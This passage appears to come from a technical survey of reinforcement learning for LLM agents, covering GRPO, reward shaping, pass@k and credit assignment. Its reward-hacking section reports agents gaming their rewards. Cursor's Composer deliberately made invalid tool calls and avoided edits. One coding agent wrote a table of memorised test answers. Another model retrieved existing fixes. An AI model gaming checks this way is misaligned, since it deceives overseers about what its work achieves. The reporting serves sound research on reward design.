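Suppose the Lisbon agent checks for an affordable hotel before buying the flight in half of its attempts. These attempts succeed 40% of the time and the others 10%, so the overall success rate is 25%, as in the example above. The average advantage is about (0.40 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +0.35 for attempts that check the hotel first and −0.35 for the rest. Training therefore makes checking first more common, even though the scoring program scores only the final bookings. The update also applies to the agent's thoughts, so if writing "the fare is non-refundable, so check the room first" makes the agent more likely to check first, training reinforces that sentence along with the searches.

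DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this effect famous. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model (one that had only been pre-trained) and rewarded it for answers that a program could verify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model's reasoning behaviours as a spontaneous result of this training, since nobody had programmed them and no outside loop prompted the model to reflect. The first version, R1-Zero, had no supervised stage, but DeepSeek added a small one for R1, partly to make the reasoning easier to read. R1's training mostly involved problems answered in a single reply, so it demonstrated planning within a reply more than planning across turns.

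This kind of training doesn't always preserve reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues told small models to think before acting in simple games. When thinking didn't lead to higher rewards, the models often went back to choosing actions directly. Some wrote thoughts that didn't match the state of the game, which an outcome reward doesn't penalise as long as the action works.

### Imitation and exploration on a map

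*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically what language models learn about planning from different training methods. It treats planning as finding a path through a network, where each node is a state, such as an arrangement of blocks, and each link is a legal move. The model receives a start and a target and must list the nodes of a valid path between them.

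Their main network had 100 nodes. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer. They trained it on ten random paths for each of about 20% of the start–target pairs and tested it on other pairs. The theorems assume that the model's next step depends only on the current node and the target, and measurements of the trained model's attention supported this assumption.

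Under that assumption, the best possible result of supervised fine-tuning is a table of frequencies. For target $i$ and current node $j$, the model's probability of going to node $k$ next is

$$P(k \mid i, j) = \frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{i,j,k'}}$$

where $N_{i,j,k}$ is how often the training paths with target $i$ went from $j$ to $k$. If the training paths never visited $j$ on the way to $i$, the model's output can be anything.

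Suppose the training data contains the paths A→B→C and B→C→D. A person asked to go from A to D would join them. No training path goes from A to D, so imitation doesn't teach the model to choose B as the first step. In this sense, the model memorises which nodes occurred together without inferring which other nodes are connected.

Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, each policy-gradient step is identical to supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just produced. The benefit comes from the new data. If the model is practising the route from Z to D and happens to find Z→A→B→C→D, it also learns that B is the right step from A towards D. In their experiments, accuracy on the test pairs rose under policy gradient and fell when they continued supervised training on the old examples.

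The disadvantage is a loss of variety. Suppose two routes to a target are equally good and the model chooses each half the time. If it happens to sample the first route, the update makes it more likely to sample that route again, and nothing pulls the probabilities back towards 50%. Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that the expected distance from an even spread over the valid moves never shrinks, even after the model has reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. Their model ended up with a single path for each pair, and further training then reduced its accuracy on new pairs.

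This proof uses raw rewards without a baseline. Under GRPO, when every attempt in a group succeeds, their advantages are all zero. The drift should therefore stop once the model always succeeds, but it can do a lot of damage before then.

A KL penalty slows the loss of variety by keeping the policy close to the model it started from. It also limits how much training can raise the probability of a valid move that the starting model was unlikely to produce. In the experiments, stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs.

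Q-learning avoids this trade-off in theory. It is an older method, common in game-playing programs but rare in language models, that estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. Wang, Shen and colleagues used the model's raw scores for the next node as these estimates. They gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for a move along a link that doesn't exist. The score of an intermediate node then settles at 1 if the move is legal and the node leads to the target, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. All the good moves get the same score, so the variety remains. Q-learning can also learn from attempts that an older or different policy made.

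These results depend on the step-by-step penalty. When training rewarded only completely valid paths, the scores lost all information about the map and accuracy fell to nearly zero. A designer can check every link in a network of 100 nodes, but nobody has a complete list of the legal and useful moves for booking a trip or fixing software, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in such tasks.

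### Reasoning collapse

A model can lose variety in its reasoning as well as in its paths. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on simple games. In several of the games, success rates rose at first and then collapsed, while the models' reasoning turned into a few repeated phrases, a pattern the researchers called the Echo Trap. One warning sign was that scores varied less between attempts at the same task. In a PPO run on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole, this variation dropped sharply at about step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90.

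Many developers watch for such problems by measuring entropy, the randomness of the model's output. In April 2026, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a failure that entropy misses. A model can write many different thoughts about a task, none of which has much to do with that task. A Lisbon agent might alternate between "compare the options carefully" and "look for the best value", and write the same things about a trip to Oslo or a broken printer. They call this template collapse. Their diagnosis splits the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

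$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is the context given to the model and $Z$ is the reasoning it writes. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety within a given context. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how well the context can be identified from the reasoning. In template collapse, $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high while $I(X;Z)$ falls towards zero.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues used a matching test. For each piece of reasoning, they calculated how likely the model would have been to write it given each task in the batch. The reasoning counted as a match if the likelihood was highest for the task it came from. With 64 tasks and completely generic reasoning, the match rate would be about 1.6%, the same as guessing.

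In the training runs without countermeasures, the match rate fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best measure of mutual information had only a moderate rank correlation with success (+0.39), but entropy's correlation had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.14).

The example with eight failures shows how collapse can happen. The advantages in that group are zero, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still push the model towards its earlier behaviour or towards randomness, whatever the task is. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted tasks by how much their scores varied and measured the updates separately. The part of the update from rewards grew with the variation, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed about the same. On tasks where every attempt scored nearly the same, the penalty and bonus made up most of the update.

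To avoid this, they skip those tasks. In each cycle, the program ranks the tasks by the variance of their scores, selects from the top down until the selected tasks account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%, and updates the weights using only those tasks. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. The average over two games and two kinds of maths problem rose from 67.6% to 74.5%. In a separate test on Sokoban, each step also took 26% to 41% less time.

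To check that score variance was responsible, researchers divided Sokoban tasks into quarters by score variance and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter reached 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the lowest. Adjusting the KL penalty or the entropy bonus mostly changed entropy and had little effect on the match rate.

The filter slightly reduced success on FrozenLake with GRPO, where most tasks had similar variance and it discarded useful data. Its benefit also disappeared when the ice was so slippery that luck determined most of the scores. A task the model never solves has no variance, so filtering can't help the model learn it.

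### New abilities or sharper old ones

That last limitation is central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. If a model learns only from its own successes, training might just make it more reliable at what it could already do, which researchers call sharpening.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on each of ten tasks. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 64 attempts it will solve practically all of them. If training makes it always solve six of the tasks and never solve the other four, its pass@1 rises to 60% and its pass@64 falls to 60%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that training often improved pass@1 but failed to raise,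 and sometimes lowered, pass@k for large $k$.

Newer work on maths problems broadly fits the sharpening view. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on 120 competition problems. Training almost doubled its success rate on single attempts, from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models solved about the same share, 61.4% and 61.6%.

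They then let the untrained model write each answer, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. Replacing only about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did alone. So a model can gain the useful choices learned in training without the full loss of variety.

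For agents, the evidence is mixed. Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models with the finished versions that their developers released, on shopping and tool-use tasks. The finished models did better on a single attempt, but with 128 attempts the base models usually matched or overtook them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B never solved 12.4% of tasks, while the finished version never solved 44.0%. Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the finished models reflect everything the developers did after pre-training. The base models also used a different scaffold because they needed help formatting tool calls.

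A more controlled experiment by Oh and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added only reinforcement learning. They also tried an adaptive version that made the model's choices more random on tasks it kept failing and less random on tasks it had mastered. These are the averages of five runs with GRPO:

| Task | Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
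| Sokoban | Before training | 20.7% | 76.6% |
| Sokoban | GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% |
| Sokoban | Adaptive GRPO | 39.1% | 72.5% |
| FrozenLake | Before training | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| FrozenLake | GRPO | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| FrozenLake | Adaptive GRPO | 67.3% | 81.2% |

Some of the lost range therefore comes from how the attempts are sampled during training, and developers can get part of it back.

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported the opposite. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on FrozenLake, programming, database queries and tool use, and the trained models stayed ahead up to 128 attempts. The same was true on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic set of command-line tasks.

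The two results on FrozenLake conflict, and the number of turns may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 70 turns on a non-slippery version of the game. Oh and colleagues followed the set-up in *RAGEN*, which had slippery ice and a limit of five turns, though a turn could include several moves. With all 70 turns, Zhu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of the maps within eight attempts before GRPO and 72.4% after it. When they cut the limit to a quarter, the gain disappeared, with 30.3% solved before training and 28.7% after. The starting models in the two studies also differed, and nobody has run the two set-ups side by side.

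The trained models seem to need those turns to recover from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in the same situation, the trained one chose the better next action in only 42.8% of cases on FrozenLake and 46.8% in programming. After the researchers deliberately inserted an error, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases. It also finished 51.3% of the FrozenLake games with an inserted error, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. This improvement is less useful for tasks where a mistake can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

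Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, also argue that reinforcement learning can give agents new abilities. They gave a model a search tool and trained it on 200 questions, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions. Their hardest test used 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77, the GRPO model 81 and the supervised model 73.

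On questions that need searches in sequence, GRPO gained five and lost one, which is weak evidence. If each of the six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues say the expansion is specific to these questions, but GRPO also gained five and lost one on questions where the two searches were independent. The comparison between training methods gives stronger evidence. GRPO solved nine sequential questions that the supervised model never did, while the supervised model solved only one that GRPO never did.

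Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it produce long solutions that the original model didn't. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) supports this with results from a number game. Trained models solved larger puzzles and used solution structures they hadn't seen in training, although some structures stayed difficult.

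A long horizon makes this effect large. Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will finish about 0.08% of its attempts and have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 90%, it will finish about 12% of its attempts and almost certainly succeed at least once in 128. Pass@128 would then show a large gain in ability, although the model could already make each of the 20 choices before training.

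## Designing the reward

Rewarding partial progress can get training started when an agent almost never completes a task. But the agent may learn to collect the partial reward without ever finishing.

A sparse reward is given only for full success, while a dense reward also credits progress. A staged reward starts dense and becomes sparse as training goes on. The agent can receive credit for progress during the attempt, for example when it finds an affordable room, or at the end, as partial credit for an imperfect answer. Some developers train a separate process reward model to score each step, and some add rewards for parallel work or penalties for long plans.

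The controlled comparisons below used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on one travel benchmark. The main example of reward hacking comes from a company's account of its own commercial model.

### Potential-based shaping

Early attempts to reward progress sometimes backfired. In 1998, researchers gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for getting closer to its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016) covers this example in lecture slides on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that introduced the standard remedy. A Lisbon agent that received a reward of 0.1 for every booking could exploit the same flaw by repeatedly booking and cancelling refundable tickets.

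The remedy is to give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is a rough estimate of how close it is to the goal, and to pay the agent for changes in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and having a flight raises the potential from 0 to 0.5. The agent earns 0.5 for booking the flight and loses 0.5 for cancelling it, so booking and cancelling in a loop earns nothing.

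The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. With three turns, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For $T$ turns, the return with shaping is therefore

$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

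The agent can't influence the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every attempt at a task. If the designer also sets the potential of the final state to zero, shaping changes the average return of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. This is true even if the potential is a very poor guess, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, though a bad guess can slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy in some environments.

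It is easy to forget to set the potential of final states to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent learns to choose the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

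In the basic version of GRPO, correct shaping has no effect. Each attempt gets a single score, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from every score in the group, and subtracting the group average cancels this term. Shaping can help only if the algorithm treats the rewards of different turns separately.

### Tiny bonuses under GRPO

Making an untrusted bonus very small doesn't work well with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If all eight attempts at the Lisbon trip fail and one of them gets a bonus of 0.01, that attempt's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success.

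In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) found that this effect can ruin an agent. Wang trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks including the household chores in ALFWorld. At each step the agent predicted features of its next observation, and it earned a bonus when its predictions became more accurate. The bonuses in one attempt could total at most 0.1, while completing the task earned 10.

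All eleven runs that kept this bonus and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. The paper's title refers to a thought experiment about an agent that avoids surprises by sitting in a dark room. Cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size did not prevent the collapse. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation from the normalisation, the agent did about as well as one trained without the bonus.

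The 1999 proof for potential-based shaping doesn't cover the bonus. Both reward changes in a score, but the bonus uses a score that depends on the agent's own predictions as well as the state.

### Part marks for a finished plan

Designers who give partial credit for an imperfect answer deliberately keep the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which must be zero for the proof to hold. Partial credit can change what a model learns, as TravelPlanner's scoring illustrates.

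TravelPlanner is a benchmark in which an agent searches a local database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. An easy request might be a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person, for at most $1,400. A hard one might be a seven-day trip to three Texas cities for two people on a $5,000 budget, with no flights and with rooms that allow smoking. The benchmark checks each itinerary against eight commonsense rules, such as not inventing hotels and not repeating restaurants, and up to five kinds of hard constraint, such as the budget. An itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check.

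Each of the two groups of checks has a micro score, the share of checks passed, and a macro score, which is 1 if the itinerary passes all of them and 0 otherwise. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add these four scores and one more point for full success to make a dense reward with a maximum of 5. They state that this reward has the same optimal policy as one that pays only for success. This is right for a model that can learn to satisfy every request, because a perfect itinerary gets the maximum under both rewards.

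A weaker model might have to choose between two imperfect policies:

- Policy A succeeds on 40% of requests and produces something unreadable on the rest. Its average dense reward is 0.4 × 5 = 2.
- Policy B always passes the commonsense checks and three of four hard constraints, but always goes over budget. Its dense reward is 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75.

Training on the dense reward would favour B, which never succeeds. Training on the sparse reward would favour A, with or without correct potential-based shaping.

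### Four rewards on TravelPlanner

In March 2026, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tested whether such differences matter in practice. They started with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful trajectories from a much larger model, which made 9.2 tool calls on average. They then trained each model with GRPO on 1,000 other requests, with eight attempts at a time, using one of four rewards:

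- SUM adds up all the partial scores.
- MACRO adds the two macro scores and a point for full success.
- SUCCESS pays 1 for full success and 0 otherwise.
- CURRICULUM uses SUM for the first two passes through the data, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

The models were tested on 1,000 new requests. They were also tested on a different task, answering seven sets of factual questions with a tool for searching Wikipedia.

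| Test | Model size | Fine-tuned only | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS | CURRICULUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 1.5B | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| TravelPlanner | 3B | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| TravelPlanner | 7B | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| Questions (average) | 1.5B | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Questions (average) | 3B | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
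| Questions (average) | 7B | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

Every reward greatly improved performance on TravelPlanner. On much weaker evidence, Wu and colleagues also conclude that small models do best with a staged reward, that the 7B model does best with a dense one, and that rewarding only success is suboptimal.

With 1,000 test requests, two success rates near 60% must differ by about 4.3 points to exceed the usual 95% margin for sampling error. SUM's lead over SUCCESS at 7B is 1.9 points. Of the 18 comparisons between two rewards at the same model size, only SUM over CURRICULUM at 7B and CURRICULUM over MACRO at 1.5B exceed the margin, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. The models all answered the same requests, so comparing them request by request could reveal smaller differences. But each setting has only one result, and a second training run with the same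 reward could easily differ by several points.

Wu and colleagues note that SUCCESS did not come first at any of the three sizes. If all four rewards were equally good, each would have a 42% chance of missing first place all three times.

The sparse reward probably did well because the fine-tuned models already succeeded fairly often. If all requests were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure about 44% of the time for the 1.5B model and 83% for the 7B model. The choice of training tasks mattered more than the choice of reward. With CURRICULUM, the 3B model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, and 25.9% after training on hard ones alone.

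More surprisingly, SUM gave the 7B model its best success rate on TravelPlanner but its worst average on the factual questions, 5.2 points below the model that had only been fine-tuned. The score fell on all seven question sets. Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, accounts for much of the drop, but the average of the other six sets still fell by 3.3 points. With MACRO, the 7B model did slightly better on six of the seven sets than it had after fine-tuning alone.

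Wu and colleagues think the denser reward made the model overfit to the format of TravelPlanner. That is plausible, but the 3B model didn't lose anything with SUM, and at 1.5B CURRICULUM came first on travel and last on questions. A developer who wants an agent for more than one job should therefore test it on other tasks before choosing a reward, since choosing by travel scores alone would have meant picking the wrong reward at two of the three sizes.

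### Planner-R1 and model size

Planner-R1 used the same benchmark six months earlier, with five training runs for each setting, so it gives a better idea of how much results vary. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen3 models, without a supervised stage, using only 180 training requests. These are the average success rates after 500 steps, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
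|---|---|---|
| All five scores | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Macro scores and success | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Success only | 0% | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| Staged | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

The choice of reward greatly affected the 8B model but had no clear effect on the 32B model. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to size, but the 8B model was also weaker before training. It completed none of the test requests and produced no itineraries in the required format. The 32B model completed 0.6%, enough for about one group in twenty to contain a success. The 1.5B model in Wu and colleagues' experiment was far smaller, yet it learned well from the sparse reward after supervised fine-tuning. The two studies suggest that a dense reward is most useful when the model hardly ever succeeds, whatever its size.

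With the dense reward and longer training, the 8B model nearly caught up with the 32B model, reaching a best average of 56.4% compared with 56.9%. It reached 90% of the larger model's peak with a little over a quarter of the computation.

The dense reward also did less harm on other tasks than SUM did. The 32B model's success rate on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, rose from 28.0% to 33.9% after 2,000 steps. The 8B model got slightly worse at two other planning tests after 3,000 steps. It isn't clear why these results differ from those of Wu and colleagues, because the models and tests were also different.

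### Matching a reference plan

Another way to make a reward dense is to compare the agent's plan with a correct one. *PEARL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that need several tools in sequence. A 7-billion-parameter planner writes a list of sub-questions with a tool for each, and another model then carries it out. If the reference plan has $m$ steps, the planner earns $1/m$ for each step that names the same tool as the reference plan at that position.

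On ToolHop, a benchmark whose questions take about four steps on average, the system answered 56.5% correctly. With a reward only for the right final answer, it scored 23.4%, well below the 46.2% of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. As with Planner-R1, part of the problem may have been that the 7B starting model rarely succeeded, scoring 9.8% before training.

Reference matching works badly when there are several good plans. Suppose the reference for the Lisbon trip is to search flights, search hotels, book the hotel and book the flight. An agent that searches hotels first has an equally good plan but matches only the last two steps, so it scores 0.5. An agent that checks the traveller's calendar before doing the same four things scores 0, because every step is one place late. GRPO would make both plans less likely if most of the group matched the reference.

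The reward can also be too generous. It ignores the sub-questions, so a planned search for something irrelevant, such as hotels in Porto, would get full marks for that step. Wang, Lu and colleagues say that the reward penalises overlong plans, but under their formula extra steps at the end add nothing to the score, so a perfect plan followed by ten unnecessary searches would still score 1.

These problems are smaller on ToolHop, where each answer usually feeds into the next question and the order is mostly fixed. For tasks with more freedom, running the plan and checking the result is safer and avoids the need to write a reference plan for every training task.

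### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Some cases are fairly harmless. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a maths checker that looked for a boxed answer but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. During training, the models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.

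A more serious case involved Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains the model on its interactions with real users, sometimes releasing a new version every five hours. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

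Composer then learned a less obvious way to exploit its reward. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Asking is often appropriate, so this behaviour is hard to identify from a single conversation. Cursor noticed it by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward to stop the decline in edits.

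Long tasks make reward hacking worse because they give the agent more opportunities and make its work harder to check. In May 2026, Cursor described training tasks in which Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program and was rewarded for passing tests. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface.

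GRPO strongly reinforces shortcuts when a task is too hard for the model to solve as intended, because the attempt that uses a shortcut may be the only one in its group scored as a success.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how the problem grows with task size. They gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was at most 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points for some projects over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the tests instead of a compiler.

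These agents revised their code against the tests without any change to their weights, so the study doesn't show what training would do. The gap also includes ordinary bugs in how features interact. But the visible tests would still make a poor reward, because the memorised table would get full marks.

Designers can close loopholes by hiding some tests, removing leftover files and cutting off the internet. In an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. But designers still have to think of each loophole, and a model in training makes far more attempts than anyone can read.

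### Work that no program can check

A program can check whether a trip costs less than €900, but not whether a report on where to stay in Lisbon is any good. For work like the report, the reward has to come from people or another model.

Cursor rewards Composer using people's reactions, such as whether they keep its edits or send an unhappy reply. These reactions are easy to collect when the product has many users, but they are noisy and may come long after the decisions that caused them. Users may also keep code whose faults they haven't noticed.

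A developer can instead train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The usual problem with this method, described in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), is that the model in training finds flaws in the reward model and gets high scores for incoherent or unwanted text. A third option is to use a general-purpose language model as a judge. According to Wu and colleagues, an AI travel agent called DeepTravel combines a judge's scores for individual actions with a reward for the whole trip.

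Judges often work from a rubric, a list of specific criteria. For the Lisbon report, the criteria might be that it compares at least three neighbourhoods, gives a source for each price and mentions noise at night. The judge decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total. The rubric replaces a vague question about quality with several narrower ones, and a person can read and correct the list. But a rubric also gives part marks, so it has the same weakness as the dense TravelPlanner reward. A report that covers every item shallowly could score higher than one that gives better advice but doesn't mention noise.

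GRPO can also magnify random differences between a judge's scores for equally good reports, as it does with tiny bonuses. Averaging several judgements of each report would reduce these differences, and not dividing by the standard deviation would stop GRPO from magnifying those that remain.

Potential-based shaping is a safer way to use a judge when a reliable final reward also exists. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) turns a language model's feedback into a potential, so mistaken feedback can't change which policy is best. This could help an agent learn to book trips, because a program can check the final bookings. It can't solve the problem of the Lisbon report, where the judge's opinion is the final reward.

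Even TravelPlanner depends partly on a model's judgement. The agents that Wu and colleagues trained wrote their itineraries in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp converted these into structured data before the program applied its rules. Wu and colleagues compared a sample of the conversions with human ones and found close agreement. The sampled plans came from before the agents had trained against the converter, so the comparison can't rule out that the agents later learned to write itineraries that the converter misreads in their favour.

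## Assigning credit over many steps

Credit assignment means working out which turns of an attempt caused its result. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it reinforces mistakes in successful attempts and discourages good turns in failed ones.

The experiments below used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on simulated chores, shopping and web searches. The laboratories behind the strongest agents disclose little about how they assign credit.

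### One score for a long attempt

The errors from scoring whole attempts cancel out more slowly on long tasks, because each turn usually has less effect on the result. A choice that raises the success rate from 25% to 75% stands out from chance by about two standard errors after roughly eight attempts with each option. A choice that raises it from 45% to 55% needs about 200 attempts with each.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, shows how long agent tasks can run. Attempts at ALFWorld chores and WebShop purchases typically take 5 to 20 turns and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Tasks in OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, can take 100 turns and a million tokens.

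No universal multiplier describes how much worse the learning signal for each action gets with more turns, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the updates from different turns are correlated. The survey estimates at one point that the signal is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one, but later rejects any universal multiplier.

### Eight attempts at one fork

Suppose eight attempts reach the same state, in which the agent has found a flight and must choose between booking a room now (A) and looking for a cheaper one (B). The agent chooses A in four attempts, three of which succeed, and B in the other four, one of which succeeds. Half of the attempts succeed, so the mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

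| Choice and result | Attempts | Credit from the whole attempt | Credit from comparing A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 3 | +1 | +0.5 |
| A, failure | 1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| B, success | 1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| B, failure | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |

The last column is the success rate of the chosen action minus the 50% average, divided by 0.5. Whole-attempt scoring gives two of the eight choices the wrong sign, but its averages are still right (+0.5 for A and −0.5 for B), so the total push towards A is the same. However, it mis-scores the other turns by giving them +1 or −1 depending on how the trip turned out, whereas a comparison at the fork gives credit only to the choice made there.

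Whole-attempt scoring has a second problem when only some attempts reach the fork. Suppose eight more attempts fail before they get there, lowering the overall success rate to 25%. A success now scores +1.73 and a failure −0.58, so choice A averages about +1.15 and choice B averages zero. Training no longer discourages B, even though B succeeds only a third as often as A. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, identify this as a basic flaw of GRPO for agents. GRPO's baseline reflects the agent's chance of success at the start of the task, but that chance changes with every turn.

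### Grouping by repeated states

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, looks for such forks in attempts that GRPO has already collected. The program finds all the turns, across attempts at the same task, where the agent saw an identical observation. It then compares what followed:

$$A^{S}_t = \frac{g_t - \mu_{\mathcal{G}}}{\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}}, \qquad A_t = A^{E}_t + \omega A^{S}_t$$

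Here $g_t$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onwards, and $\mu_{\mathcal{G}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the turns that share the observation. $A^{E}_t$ is the whole-attempt advantage, and $\omega$ is a fixed weight.

GiGPO compares individual continuations without averaging them by action, so in the example with eight attempts it would give the same +1 and −1 as GRPO if the attempts were equally long. It helps with sixteen attempts because its baseline at the fork is still 50%.

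It also helps identify detours. Suppose the agent sees the same list of hotels at turns 3 and 10 and completes the task at turn 15. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the return is 0.54 from turn 3 and 0.77 from turn 10, so the action at turn 3, which led back to the same list, gets less credit than the action at turn 10.

The comparison needs no second network or extra attempts, but it needs repeated observations. A simulated kitchen produces the same text repeatedly, while a page of live fares may never repeat exactly. Identical observations can also come after different histories. For example, two agents may reach the same payment page, one with €300 left and the other with €50.

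In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, GiGPO raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 90.8%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO.

### Learned value functions

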